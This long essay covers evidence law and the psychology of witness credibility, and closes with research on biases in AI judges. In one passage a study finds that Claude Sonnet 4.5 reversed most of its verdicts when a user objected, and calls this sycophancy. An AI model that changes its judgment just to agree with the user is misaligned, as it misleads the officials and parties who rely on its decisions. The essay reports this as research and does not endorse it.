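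William Thompson and Nicholas Scurich came closer to testing sensitivity in *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence* (2019). They gave jurors at a county courthouse a case that depended on a dentist's comparison of bite marks. Jurors found the dentist less credible, and convicted less often, when he admitted that the comparison was subjective or that he had known irrelevant and possibly biasing facts about the case. The results also suggested that an expert could protect his credibility by working without access to such facts. If so, jurors were responding to a real difference in method. This is hard to reconcile with Chorn and Kovera's result, since both experiments concerned an expert who had seen possibly biasing information. Perhaps jurors can more easily see how a detective's suspicions could sway a subjective comparison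 than how a teacher's could sway an intelligence test.

The content of a lawyer's questions also matters. In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), mock jurors heard two opposing experts, one of whom relied on weaker research. All the jurors heard questions about peripheral matters such as credentials, and half also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker research. Individual jurors who heard these additional questions were more likely to side with the better-supported expert. The researchers interpret this as a sensitivity effect. But only the weaker expert faced the additional criticism, so jurors who simply turned against whichever expert was criticized more would have produced much the same result. An experiment in which a lawyer unfairly attacked the stronger research would help distinguish these explanations.

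During deliberation, groups were more likely to reach the better-supported verdict when jurors who favored the stronger expert talked more about peripheral matters, such as credentials. Salerno and colleagues think such arguments persuade jurors who can't or won't follow the science. They would presumably work just as well for jurors who favored the weaker expert.

### Withholding the evidence

Most of these questioners challenged the witness without having anything to check the answers against. Interviewers do much better when they have information that the witness doesn't know they have. Suppose the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on a stolen briefcase. If they tell him at once, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for having touched it. If they first ask him to describe his day, and then whether he saw or handled any bags, a guilty suspect may deny touching it. An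 innocent person who moved the briefcase to reach a shelf has less reason to hide that. The interviewer mentions the fingerprints only after the suspect has committed himself to an account, a technique psychologists call the strategic use of evidence.

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested the method in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006) by teaching it to half of 82 police trainees. Each trainee then interviewed one mock suspect, who was either lying or telling the truth. The trained interviewers judged 85% of the suspects correctly, and the untrained interviewers 56%. If those rates held equally for liars and truth-tellers, the likelihood ratios would be about 5.8 with training and 1.3 without it. The untrained interviewers did about as well as observers who watch a stranger on video. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when the interviewer was trained, so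 the trained interviewers could detect lies without reading faces.

This is among the largest improvements in the lie-detection literature, but it comes from only 41 interviews in each group and depends on favorable conditions. The evidence was genuine, and an innocent suspect had little reason to forget or conceal what it showed. In a real case, a frightened innocent person might deny touching the briefcase, or might not remember touching it if the police ask months later. If the fingerprint match is wrong, an honest suspect will contradict it and appear to be lying. The method is also designed to catch lies. A sincere but mistaken eyewitness has nothing to conceal, so she will contradict the evidence only if it bears on her mistake.

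It is also hard to use in a criminal trial, where prosecutors usually have to show the defense their evidence in advance. It fits better in an early police interview, or at a benefits office that holds records the claimant has not yet discussed. But an office that decides the claim should let the claimant explain a contradiction before treating it as a lie.

### When cross-examination helps

Wise and colleagues argue that cross-examination can expose a mistaken eyewitness only if the lawyer knows which facts cast doubt on the identification, and the jurors understand those facts and can apply them to the case. Lawyers often don't know which facts matter. In one survey they describe, 73 American prosecutors answered 47% of questions about eyewitness memory correctly, while 1,184 defense lawyers answered 78% correctly. The defense lawyers' higher score seems to come partly from a general distrust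 of eyewitnesses, so it may overstate what they know.

A lawyer who knows the psychology also needs to know what happened in the case. Defense lawyers in the United States are usually absent when the police show a witness photographs. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe an experiment in which people running a lineup were far more likely to smile at a witness who picked the suspect if they knew who the suspect was. A lawyer who was not in the room has no reason to ask about a smile, and the witness may not have noticed it.

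A professional who replaced the jury might not understand the answers. Chorn and Kovera also gave descriptions of the intelligence test to 111 judges and 95 lawyers. The judges were as willing to admit the poor versions as the good one, and the quality of the test did not affect whether the lawyers would try to exclude it, though the lawyers did rate the less consistent test lower. Explaining how a flaw affects the result, as Helm's training direction does for memory, seems more promising than only naming the flaw.

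The witness's answers also have to be checkable. Lebensfeld and Smalarz's witnesses could not reliably say how much the feedback had raised their confidence, so only a note made at the lineup could have shown the increase. Without such records, an AI judge reading the transcript of a cross-examination may learn only which witness yielded to the questioning.

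## Theory of the burden of proof and of corroboration

A fact-finder who is still unsure whom to believe at the end of a trial has to decide anyway. The standard of proof sets how sure the fact-finder must be to treat a claim as proved. Some legal systems add a corroboration rule, which stops a court from acting on one witness's word alone, even if the fact-finder believes it. Probability theory helps show which mistakes each rule can prevent. Only a minority of legal scholars accept it as a model of trials, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), and critics' objections have produced a rival theory.

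### The standard of proof as a threshold

Suppose a fact-finder thinks that a claim has probability p of being true. Let A be the cost of accepting the claim if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Rejecting has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, which rearranges to:

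p > A / (A + R)

In most civil cases, wrongly making a defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly giving a plaintiff nothing, so the threshold is 0.5, which matches "more likely than not." If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. American courts also have an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence," for decisions such as committing someone to a hospital against their will. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a threshold of 0.75 to 0.8 for this standard, which would make a wrongful commitment three to four times as bad as a wrongful refusal to commit.

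The threshold can also be below 0.5. If a benefits agency thinks refusing a genuine claimant is three times as bad as paying a false one, it should pay any claim with more than a 25% chance of being genuine.

*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) notes that most courts do not let prosecutors put a figure on reasonable doubt. Tribe warned in 1971 that precise figures would lead jurors to see their role as mechanical. A numerical threshold is harder to avoid with an automated adjudicator. If the system returns whichever answer it rates as more probable, it has a threshold of 0.5, whether or not anyone chose that figure.

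The ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on the strength of the cases a court hears, so a conviction threshold of 0.9 does not guarantee nine wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. If 100 defendants each have a 95% chance of being guilty, the court convicts them all, and about five are innocent. If each has an 85% chance, it acquits them all, and about 85 are guilty. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest total errors, so criminal courts accept more errors overall to convict fewer innocent people. Raising the standard deliberately creates a skepticism effect. Reducing both wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions requires better evidence or a better judge of it.

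The formula also assumes that the fact-finder's probabilities are well calibrated. If jurors who feel 95% sure are right only 80% of the time, they will convict under a standard of 0.91, and one in five of the people they convict at that level of certainty will be innocent. A confident but mistaken witness can push the jurors' estimate past the threshold, and raising the threshold helps little once they feel certain.

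### When the evidence runs out

Unlike a historian who can't tell whether a letter is genuine, a judge can't leave the question open, because an undecided lawsuit leaves the money where it is, and the side that has it wins. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge may not answer *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear." If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the side with the burden of proof loses.

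Lawyers distinguish two burdens of proof. A side with the burden of production must present enough evidence that a reasonable fact-finder could decide in its favor, and the judge can end the case early if it doesn't. A side with the burden of persuasion must have met the standard of proof by the end of the case. Suppose a cyclist sues a driver for speeding. If she has no evidence of his speed, the judge can dismiss her claim without hearing from him. If one bystander says he was speeding and another says he wasn't, she has met the burden of production, but she still loses if the judge finds the two bystanders equally convincing.

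A claimant can lose even if no one finds that she lied. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a rumor that a defendant spent the night of the crime in a bar. The rumor is weak evidence that he was there, but it is not strong evidence that he wasn't. Similarly, an asylum applicant with few documents may fail to prove her story, but the lack of documents is little reason to think her dishonest. An automated adjudicator that can return only "true" or "false" cannot record the difference between failing to prove a claim and lying.

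Linna and Linna warn that burden-of-proof rules can be complex and are often unwritten. An AI system that decides a case on weak evidence without applying these rules, they argue, bypasses a basic safeguard. They add that training a model on more legal texts will not help it determine whether a particular person was in a particular place at a given time. A system could decline to answer and pass the file to an official, but the official would need the same rules to decide the case.

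### Claims with several parts

Most legal claims have more than one part, which is a problem for a simple probability threshold. In one of Cheng's examples, a woman says a driver was speeding and the crash injured her neck. The driver says he wasn't speeding and her neck was already bad. Suppose her two claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.7. Each passes the threshold of 0.5, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If she had to prove three independent claims, each with a probability of 0.6, the probability that all three are true would be 0.216.

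The common law seems to let a plaintiff win if she proves each element of her claim to the required standard. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1977 that probability theory can't account for this, and scholars call the difficulty the conjunction problem. The problem is smaller when the elements tend to be true together. If two elements each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how they are related.

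The law isn't obviously right here. A court trying to minimize errors should reject a claim that has a 22% chance of being wholly true. But under that rule, the driver could make the woman's task harder just by disputing more. She would need to prove his speed to a probability of just over 0.5 if he contested only that, but would need about 0.71 on each point if he also contested the cause of her injury.

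The same arithmetic applies to an AI judge that checks a long answer one statement at a time. If ten independent statements each have a 95% chance of being true, the whole answer has about a 60% chance of being correct.

### Proof by statistics alone

Cohen also described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and no witness can identify who paid. They sue one spectator at random. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, which passes the civil threshold. By the same reasoning, they could sue all 1,000 people and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

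Most people think the spectator should not lose, and American courts have generally refused to award damages on such evidence. In a similar puzzle, based on a 1945 Massachusetts case, an unidentified blue bus forces a driver off the road. One company runs 80% of the blue buses in town, but that share alone doesn't seem enough to make the company pay.

It is hard to say why. One suggestion is that the plaintiff should have produced more evidence, and that its absence counts against her. This might be fair in the bus case, where she could perhaps have looked for other witnesses, but at the rodeo there was nothing more to find. Another suggestion is that such verdicts give nobody a reason to obey the law, since the spectator faces the same lawsuit whether he pays or not.

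Some scholars think the intuition is a bias, because courts readily rely on eyewitnesses who may be less reliable than the statistics. Research on eyewitnesses partly supports this view. In the study that Helm and Chen described, if an identification had an even chance of being correct, learning that people believed it would raise that chance only to 60%, well below the 80% in the bus case. Courts also accept some statistical proof. Some American appeals courts have held that a DNA match from a database search can be enough to convict without other evidence.

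An agency that handles claims in bulk faces the rodeo problem every day. If 60% of claims of a certain type turn out to be false, a threshold of 0.5 would make it refuse all of them unread. If the starting probabilities were also based on demographic groups, innocent members of a group with a higher rate of wrongdoing would be more likely to lose than other people with the same evidence against them. An agency could instead use the base rate to decide how closely to check a claim, and refuse it only if it finds evidence about that claimant.

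### Comparing explanations

The American evidence scholars Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argue that fact-finders compare the explanations the two sides offer, rather than applying probability thresholds. Under this theory, called relative plausibility, the side with the more plausible explanation wins a civil case. In a criminal case, the jury should convict if there is a plausible explanation on which the defendant is guilty and no plausible one on which he is innocent. The theory fits the "story model" of the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, in which jurors arrange the evidence into stories and choose the one that is most coherent and complete and best fits the evidence.

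The conjunction problem seems to disappear on this view, because the jury judges each story as a whole. Cheng replies that probability can do the same if courts drop the fixed threshold. Under his rule, the plaintiff wins if her story is more probable than the defendant's, given the evidence. The driver can't defend himself by saying that something in the woman's account must be wrong. He has to commit himself to one of three stories:

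| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| He was speeding and caused the injury (her story) | 0.49 |
| He was speeding, but the injury was old | 0.21 |
| He wasn't speeding, but he caused the injury | 0.21 |
| He wasn't speeding, and the injury was old | 0.09 |

The plaintiff wins because her story is more probable than each of the others. The old threshold of 0.5 is a special case that applies when the defendant's only possible story is that the plaintiff's is false.

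The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that the driver's three stories have a combined probability of 0.51, and he should win if any of them is true. The objection is stronger when there are three elements, each with a probability of 0.6. The plaintiff's story then has a probability of 0.216 and its closest rival 0.144, so she wins despite a 78% chance that she isn't entitled to win. Cheng answers that the defendant may combine possibilities within one legal element, such as every legal speed under "I wasn't speeding", but not across several elements. This follows the structure of the law but doesn't reduce the number of wrong verdicts.

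Cheng's rule also resolves the rodeo case. He assumes that the two sides' stories are equally probable at the start, and that the fact-finder then asks how much more probable the evidence is under one story than under the other. The organizers would have counted 499 payments whether or not this spectator had paid, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and they lose. If a witness saw him climb over the wall, the ratio rises well above 1. The same test explains why courts accept studies of disease rates as evidence that a chemical is harmful, since the results would probably have been different if the chemical were harmless.

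Cheng acknowledges that his rule ignores base rates, so the organizers would lose even if 999 of the 1,000 spectators hadn't paid. Christian Dahlman, another evidence scholar, disputes the premise, arguing that under plausible assumptions such statistics have a likelihood ratio well above 1.

Relative plausibility has also drawn criticism. Schwartz and Sober argue that it doesn't avoid the conjunction problem. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, tends to agree that it is the best account of how courts decide, but objects that Pardo and Allen present this as an empirical claim without offering data or testable hypotheses. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, also finds the theory an attractive description and thinks it is compatible with probability theory.

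Even if people do compare stories, doing so can be a risky way to decide a case. If the plaintiff's story has a 30% chance of being true and the defendant's has 10%, the plaintiff wins even though probably neither story is true. Cheng relies on the burden of production to keep out cases in which both stories are ridiculous, but a story can be improbable without being ridiculous. Plausibility can also mislead, because every added detail makes a story less probable, yet mock jurors found a witness more convincing when she recalled trivial details. An AI judge that only has to pick the better of two debaters will likewise name a winner even when both are wrong.

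### When witnesses agree

A second witness can help in a way that a higher threshold can't, because she brings new evidence. Suppose that each of two witnesses is four times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. The fact-finder starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The first witness raises the odds to 4 to 1, which is 80%. If the second is independent, the fact-finder multiplies by four again and reaches 16 to 1, or 94%:

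final odds = starting odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

Two witnesses are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, the first witness's answer gives no further clue to the second's. Their answers will still often match, because both tend to say what is true. They would not be independent if they had talked to each other beforehand, read the same newspaper report or, for AI models, learned the same error in training.

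To see how much this matters, suppose that the second witness simply repeats the first with probability c and otherwise answers independently. Let t be the chance that an independent witness makes the claim if it is true, and f the chance that she makes it if it is false. When both witnesses make the claim, their joint likelihood ratio is:

(t / f) × [c + (1 − c) × t] / [c + (1 − c) × f]

The first part is the value of the first witness, and the rest is what the second adds. If t is 0.8, f is 0.2, and the second witness copies the first half the time, her testimony multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The joint ratio is then 6, compared with 16 for independent witnesses, and the final probability is 86% instead of 94%. If she always copies, she adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%.

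The result depends on the values of t and f as well as on their ratio. In the last column of the table, t is 0.04 and f is 0.01, which represents a claim that few witnesses would make unprompted, such as a very specific detail.

| Chance that the second witness copies | Probability of an ordinary claim (t = 0.8, f = 0.2) | Probability of an unusual claim (t = 0.04, f = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 94% |
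| 10% | 92% | 83% |
| 50% | 86% | 80% |
| Always | 80% | 80% |

A 10% chance of copying barely reduces the second witness's value for the ordinary claim but removes most of it for the unusual one. Independent witnesses would seldom both mention an unusual detail, so when two witnesses do, copying is a likely explanation even if it seemed improbable beforehand. Matching unusual details are therefore strong evidence only if an investigator can rule out contact between the witnesses.

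Cohen thought that probability theory made agreement between witnesses look less impressive than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how much agreement raises the probability that they are right as a question that needs more work. But multiplying likelihood ratios can produce a large increase if there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names a man, there is a 50% chance that he is the culprit. If a second, independent witness names the same man, the chance rises to 90%, because two mistaken witnesses would usually name different people.

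In real cases, mistakes are rarely spread so evenly. The two victims who identified Ronald Cotton at his second trial could easily have made the same mistake, because he looked so much like Bobby Poole.

Courts have made serious errors by assuming that pieces of evidence are independent. In 1964 Los Angeles police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins for a robbery because they matched descriptions of the robbers. A mathematician multiplied the frequencies of six features, including a man with a beard, a man with a mustache and a yellow convertible, and got odds of 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968. The features were not independent, since men with beards often have mustaches too, and nobody had reliably measured the frequencies.

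In England, two of Sally Clark's sons died within weeks of birth, in 1996 and 1998. A pediatrician put the chance of one such natural death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But a genetic or environmental cause could make a second death in the same family much more likely. A jury convicted her of murdering both children, and an appeal court eventually cleared her.

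### Two-witness rules in law

Courts were counting witnesses long before anyone had worked out this arithmetic. *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against CLB* (2023), a judgment of Scotland's highest criminal court, the High Court of Justiciary, traces the practice to Roman and church law and to the Bible, which requires more than one witness before a court may put someone to death. Medieval courts had often left hard cases to God through trial by ordeal. After a church council abolished the ordeal in 1215, judges had to decide these cases themselves, and people had little confidence in their judgment. Roman-canon procedure, which spread across continental Europe, came to require two witnesses or a confession. For a long time, circumstantial evidence was not enough, even when it supported the testimony of a witness.

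The two-witness rule limited the harm that a gullible or corrupt judge could do, but few murders have two eyewitnesses. If one witness had seen a man run from the victim's house with a bloody knife, the court still could not sentence him to death unless he confessed. The law therefore allowed judges to order torture when they already had substantial evidence, such as a single eyewitness. They were supposed to check that the confession contained details only the culprit would know, but an interrogator could supply those details through his questions. Because the law demanded unusually strong proof, courts came to rely on confessions under torture, one of the least trustworthy kinds of evidence. The system weakened from the seventeenth century onward, as judges gained more power to punish on circumstantial evidence.

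English courts, which used juries, never adopted a general two-witness rule, but they and their American successors required or encouraged corroboration where they saw a particular danger:

- **Treason.** Governments have used false accusations of treason against their opponents. The U.S. Constitution requires two witnesses to the same overt act, or a confession in open court.
- **Perjury.** With a single accuser, the case may be one person's oath against another's. English law still bars a conviction that rests on one witness's word that a statement was false.
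- **Accomplices.** A criminal who testifies against a partner may get a lighter sentence for it. California, New York and Texas require corroboration of such testimony, while American federal courts do not.

English judges also once had to warn juries about convicting on the uncorroborated word of an accomplice or of someone who reported a sexual offense. Parliament abolished both requirements in 1994. Accomplices often have an obvious reason to lie, but the warning about sexual offenses cast suspicion on a whole class of victims.

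### Scotland's general requirement

Scotland still requires corroboration for crimes in general. It can come from a second eyewitness or from circumstances that another witness describes. The prosecution can also prove a case entirely from circumstances, with a different witness for each. At the end of the prosecution's evidence, the defense can argue that there is no case to answer, and if the judge finds too little corroboration, the case does not go to the jury.

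Scottish judges have disagreed for more than a century about what needs corroborating. In an 1893 decision, a judge held that the case as a whole needed two witnesses but any single fact needed only one. In 1909 the same judge added that every crucial fact needed two. In rape cases this meant that the prosecution had to corroborate separately that intercourse took place, that the complainer did not consent, and that the accused was responsible. Under a 1997 ruling, a witness who saw the complainer in distress soon afterward could corroborate her lack of consent, but not her account of what the accused had done.

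Seven judges overturned that ruling in 2023, after a jury acquitted a man accused of raping his neighbor while her boyfriend was briefly out of the flat. The boyfriend had testified that the accused came to the door apparently naked and that the woman was crying and screaming that her neighbor had raped her. Judiciary of Scotland's *Lord Advocate's Reference No. 1 of 2023* (2023) explains that distress observed by someone else, and what the complainer says while distressed, can each now corroborate her whole account of the rape.

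A year later, nine judges went further in *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM* (leading opinion by Carloway, 2024). They held that a complainer's statement soon after the crime can corroborate her later testimony, even if she shows no distress. The statement can corroborate both essential points, that the crime happened and that the accused committed it. In one of the two trials behind the ruling, passers-by had found a woman crying hysterically at a bus stop, and she told them, "I've been raped." Lady Dorrian agreed with the ruling, reasoning that the person who heard the statement is an independent source.

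Lady Paton disagreed about identity. She wrote that if the complainer names her attacker to a passer-by and again in court, the complainer is still the only true source for the name. A prompt statement leaves little time to invent a story but does not protect against an honest mistake about who the man was. She pointed out that Scotland lacked some safeguards found elsewhere, such as unanimous juries. The Scottish judges' manual also warns against counting one source twice, for instance when two people testify that they heard the accused make the same confession.

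Lady Paton has the stronger argument about independence. The passer-by's testimony is good evidence that the complainer made the statement and, if she was muddy and crying, that something had happened to her. But if the complainer mistook one man for another, both her statements contain the same mistake, so in the copying formula the second adds nothing about the man's identity. An early statement is still valuable because, like early confidence at a lineup, it comes when other people have had little chance to influence it. But it can be wrong from the start, as Thompson's choice of Cotton's photograph was.

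The ruling was a large change. According to Scottish Legal News' *Solicitors concerned at ruling on corroboration*, it had been settled law that two statements from the same person could not corroborate each other. Stuart Munro of the Law Society of Scotland, the solicitors' professional body, said that prosecutors could now bring many cases that previously had too little evidence. BBC News' *Scottish judges remove barrier for rape cases going to court* reported that more prosecutions were likely, though it was unclear how many.

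Abolishing the requirement would have been more direct, but attempts to do so have failed. A 2011 review by Carloway recommended abolition, which most senior judges opposed. The Scottish government took up the idea but dropped it after Lord Bonomy, a former judge, advised keeping corroboration for confessions and hearsay, as the Morning Star reported. By 2022 most senior judges favored abolition, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Judges change views on not proven, corroboration reform* (2022). The judges in the 2023 case said that only the Scottish Parliament could abandon the requirement, but that the court decides what counts as corroboration.

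### One persuasive witness

The main attraction of a corroboration rule is that it works even if the fact-finder has completely misjudged the witness. A skilled liar, or a sincere witness who has become certain of a mistake, can leave jurors 99% sure, and no realistic standard of proof will then stop them from convicting. The rule requires further evidence however convincing the witness is. This is a serious advantage because people are poor at detecting lies and are strongly swayed by a witness's confidence. The rule also gives the police a reason to keep looking for evidence after finding one good witness.

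A corroboration requirement makes verdicts more accurate only if true accusations have independent support more often than false ones do. Suppose investigators can find such support for 60% of true accusations and 10% of false ones. The requirement then screens out 90% of false accusations, but also 40% of true ones. For a crime that usually happens in private, the figures might be 20% and 10%. The court would then reject the same share of false accusations, but 80% of true ones.

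Rape Crisis Scotland's *New changes to corroboration rules* makes this complaint about the Scottish requirement, which it says particularly affects sexual crimes. Offenders can also exploit the rule by making sure nobody else is present. The same difficulty would arise in a benefits or asylum system that required a second source, since people who fled without papers often have none.

Counting witnesses is also a crude way to weigh their evidence. In the experiments that Wixted and Wells reviewed, a highly confident identification from a fair lineup had a likelihood ratio of about 33, which would raise a 50% probability of guilt to 97%. Two independent witnesses with a ratio of 1.5 each, about the value of an identification that people merely find believable, would raise it to only 69%. A strict two-witness rule would allow a conviction only in the second case.

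## Experiments on what sways AI judges

An automated adjudicator's need for safeguards such as corroboration depends on what can mislead it. Researchers can test this by giving an AI judge two versions of each case that differ only in something that should not matter, such as the order of the evidence or the tone of a statement, and counting how often the verdict changes. Unlike a mock juror, a model can judge both versions independently, because it starts each new session with no memory of the last.

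Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each of their original prompts twice. One of their judges, Qwen3.8-27B, reversed about 9% of its verdicts on everyday user questions when it received the same prompt again. If it reversed 15% after the researchers added a misleading cue, the cue would account for only about six percentage points, a difference they call the excess.

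A changed verdict shows that the cue influenced the judge, but the new verdict may be the better one. To tell which verdict is better, researchers need cases with known answers, but legal disputes rarely have them. The results also date quickly, because models released two years apart can react to the same cue in opposite ways. A finding therefore holds only for the models tested.

### The skill of the advocate

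Judges should be open to argument, but a judge who always sides with the better lawyer is no longer deciding the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how strongly AI judges tend to side with the better lawyer. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so neither side was plainly wrong.

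GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. An AI judge then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates, and named a winner. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judge set-ups, all using models from 2025. Some set-ups used the same model but gave it more or less room to reason before answering.

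Chance decided which advocate argued which side. A judge that ignored the arguments would therefore let each advocate win about half the time, and persuadability is the distance from that half. If two advocates meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials gives a value of (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. The scale runs from 0 to 0.5, and 0.5 means that the same advocate wins every trial, whichever side it argues.

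Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of about 58% to 70% of trials, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of trials.

GPT-5 nano, a small model run with minimal reasoning, had the lowest score. It might have reached its own decision in each case and kept to it, or been unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests that help separate these explanations. In one, they swapped the order of the two arguments. In the other, they had each judge decide the case without any arguments, then gave it only an argument for the opposite side. The table shows the results for five of the judges.

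| Judge | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest | Verdicts changed by swapping the order | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

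GPT-5 nano changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the arguments swapped places, close to the 50% expected by chance, and most one-sided arguments persuaded it. It was hard to persuade in the main experiment only because opposing arguments swayed it about equally. One-sided arguments seldom persuaded the larger models from OpenAI and Google, so their low scores probably reflect views of their own. Even so, the better advocate won about 70% of the cases these models judged when the gap in skill was widest.

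Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when it read the opposing argument afresh, but 55% when the prompt also included its earlier decision and presented the argument as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models pick up when developers train them to be helpful. This is much less of a problem in a dispute between two parties, because there is no single user to agree with. But an official who argues with a model's draft decision may get it reversed just by objecting.

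### Better arguments or better writing

A skilled advocate may win by raising a point the judge would have missed, which should improve the decision, or by making the same points more fluently, which shouldn't. To separate these effects, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. If content matters, the summary should help weaker advocates most and narrow the gap between advocates. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the drops were small and chance could explain each of them.

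A more direct test had a model argue against itself, with only one side given the real arguments. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, so content affects who wins to some extent. The gain was larger for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate.

Most AI judges were also easier to persuade in American cases than in Irish ones. Models probably know more American law than Irish law, and if they responded only to style, there would be no obvious reason for the difference. But the difference was statistically significant in only about a third of the comparisons, and there were just five cases per country.

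Human readers did not clearly agree with the AI judges about what was persuasive. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, barely more than chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 the most persuasive. Neither ranked GPT-4o the least persuasive, although the AI judges consistently did, so the AI judges were responding to something that these readers did not value. The number of arguments may partly explain the difference. All four Qwen set-ups favored the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the side that made fewer.

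Suttle and Lillis did not test senior lawyers or judges on the same cases, so it is unclear whether a human court would lean less toward the better advocate. They regard the acceptable level of persuadability as a political question, partly because it affects people who argue badly. A claimant who writes her own submission to a benefits agency may face an opponent who uses a strong AI model, and with these AI judges, that difference could matter more than anything else in a close case.

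### The order of the evidence

In probability theory, the order in which a fact-finder hears two pieces of evidence makes no difference, because multiplying the starting odds by two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order. People's judgments do depend on order. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2005 experiment in which jurors were more likely to reach a guilty verdict when incriminating evidence came late in the trial, even though they had been asked not to judge until they had heard everything.

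In a 2025 study by Wojciechowski and colleagues, Polish judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and laypeople read six simplified criminal cases based on real ones. Each case had one part that pointed to guilt and another that pointed to innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), and in half the conditions they also rated it halfway through. Bessis and colleagues reran the study on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and collected 720 final ratings from each model.

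| Who judged | When they gave ratings | Mean guilt, incriminating part first | Mean guilt, incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | End only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Halfway and end | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | End only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Halfway and end | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | End only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Halfway and end | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

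People and both models judged the defendant more likely to be guilty when the incriminating part came last. The order affected GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at least as much as it affected people. The effect was much smaller but still present in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

The halfway rating made people give more weight to whatever they read next. It made GPT-4o harsher in either order, by 0.7 points when the incriminating part came first and by 1.3 when it came last. GPT-5.2 became harsher only when the incriminating part came last. Bessis and colleagues can't tell whether the harsher ratings came from anchoring on the earlier number or from the extra step, since they did not try a halfway question about something other than guilt. Either way, if an agency has a model score a claim on arrival and again after the claimant replies, the first score may shift the second.

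When people give more weight to the latest evidence, the usual explanation is that they remember it best. This explanation fits a model less well, because the model has the whole case in its input when it answers. Bessis and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the tendency from ordinary writing, where a later statement often corrects or concludes what came before.

The researchers also tried to remove the order effect by changing the instructions. They told the model to act as a legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case. Asking GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect from roughly 1.5 points to 1.2, and the other two instructions made no reliable difference. None of the instructions reduced the effect in GPT-5.2, and the one about justification roughly doubled it, from about 0.4 points to 0.8. Telling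 a model to be ready to justify its rating might make it give more weight to the details it has just read, though the experiment wasn't designed to explain the increase.

The cases were short and simplified, and the models read them in English translation. A shift of half a point on a ten-point scale would not change most verdicts, but it could decide a close case. Changing the procedure is likely to work better than changing the instructions. A court can hear the evidence only once, but an agency can run an AI judge on the evidence in both orders and average the ratings, so that each part of the case comes last once.

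### Confident wording

In mock trials, a witness's confidence changes verdicts more reliably than any other feature. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple looked for a similar effect in AI judges in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). They mostly used pairs of summaries that a single model had written to convey the same content, so there was no reason to prefer either one. They made one summary more assertive without changing its facts, and asked a judge which was better. The five judges were small open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, although the paper appeared in May 2026.

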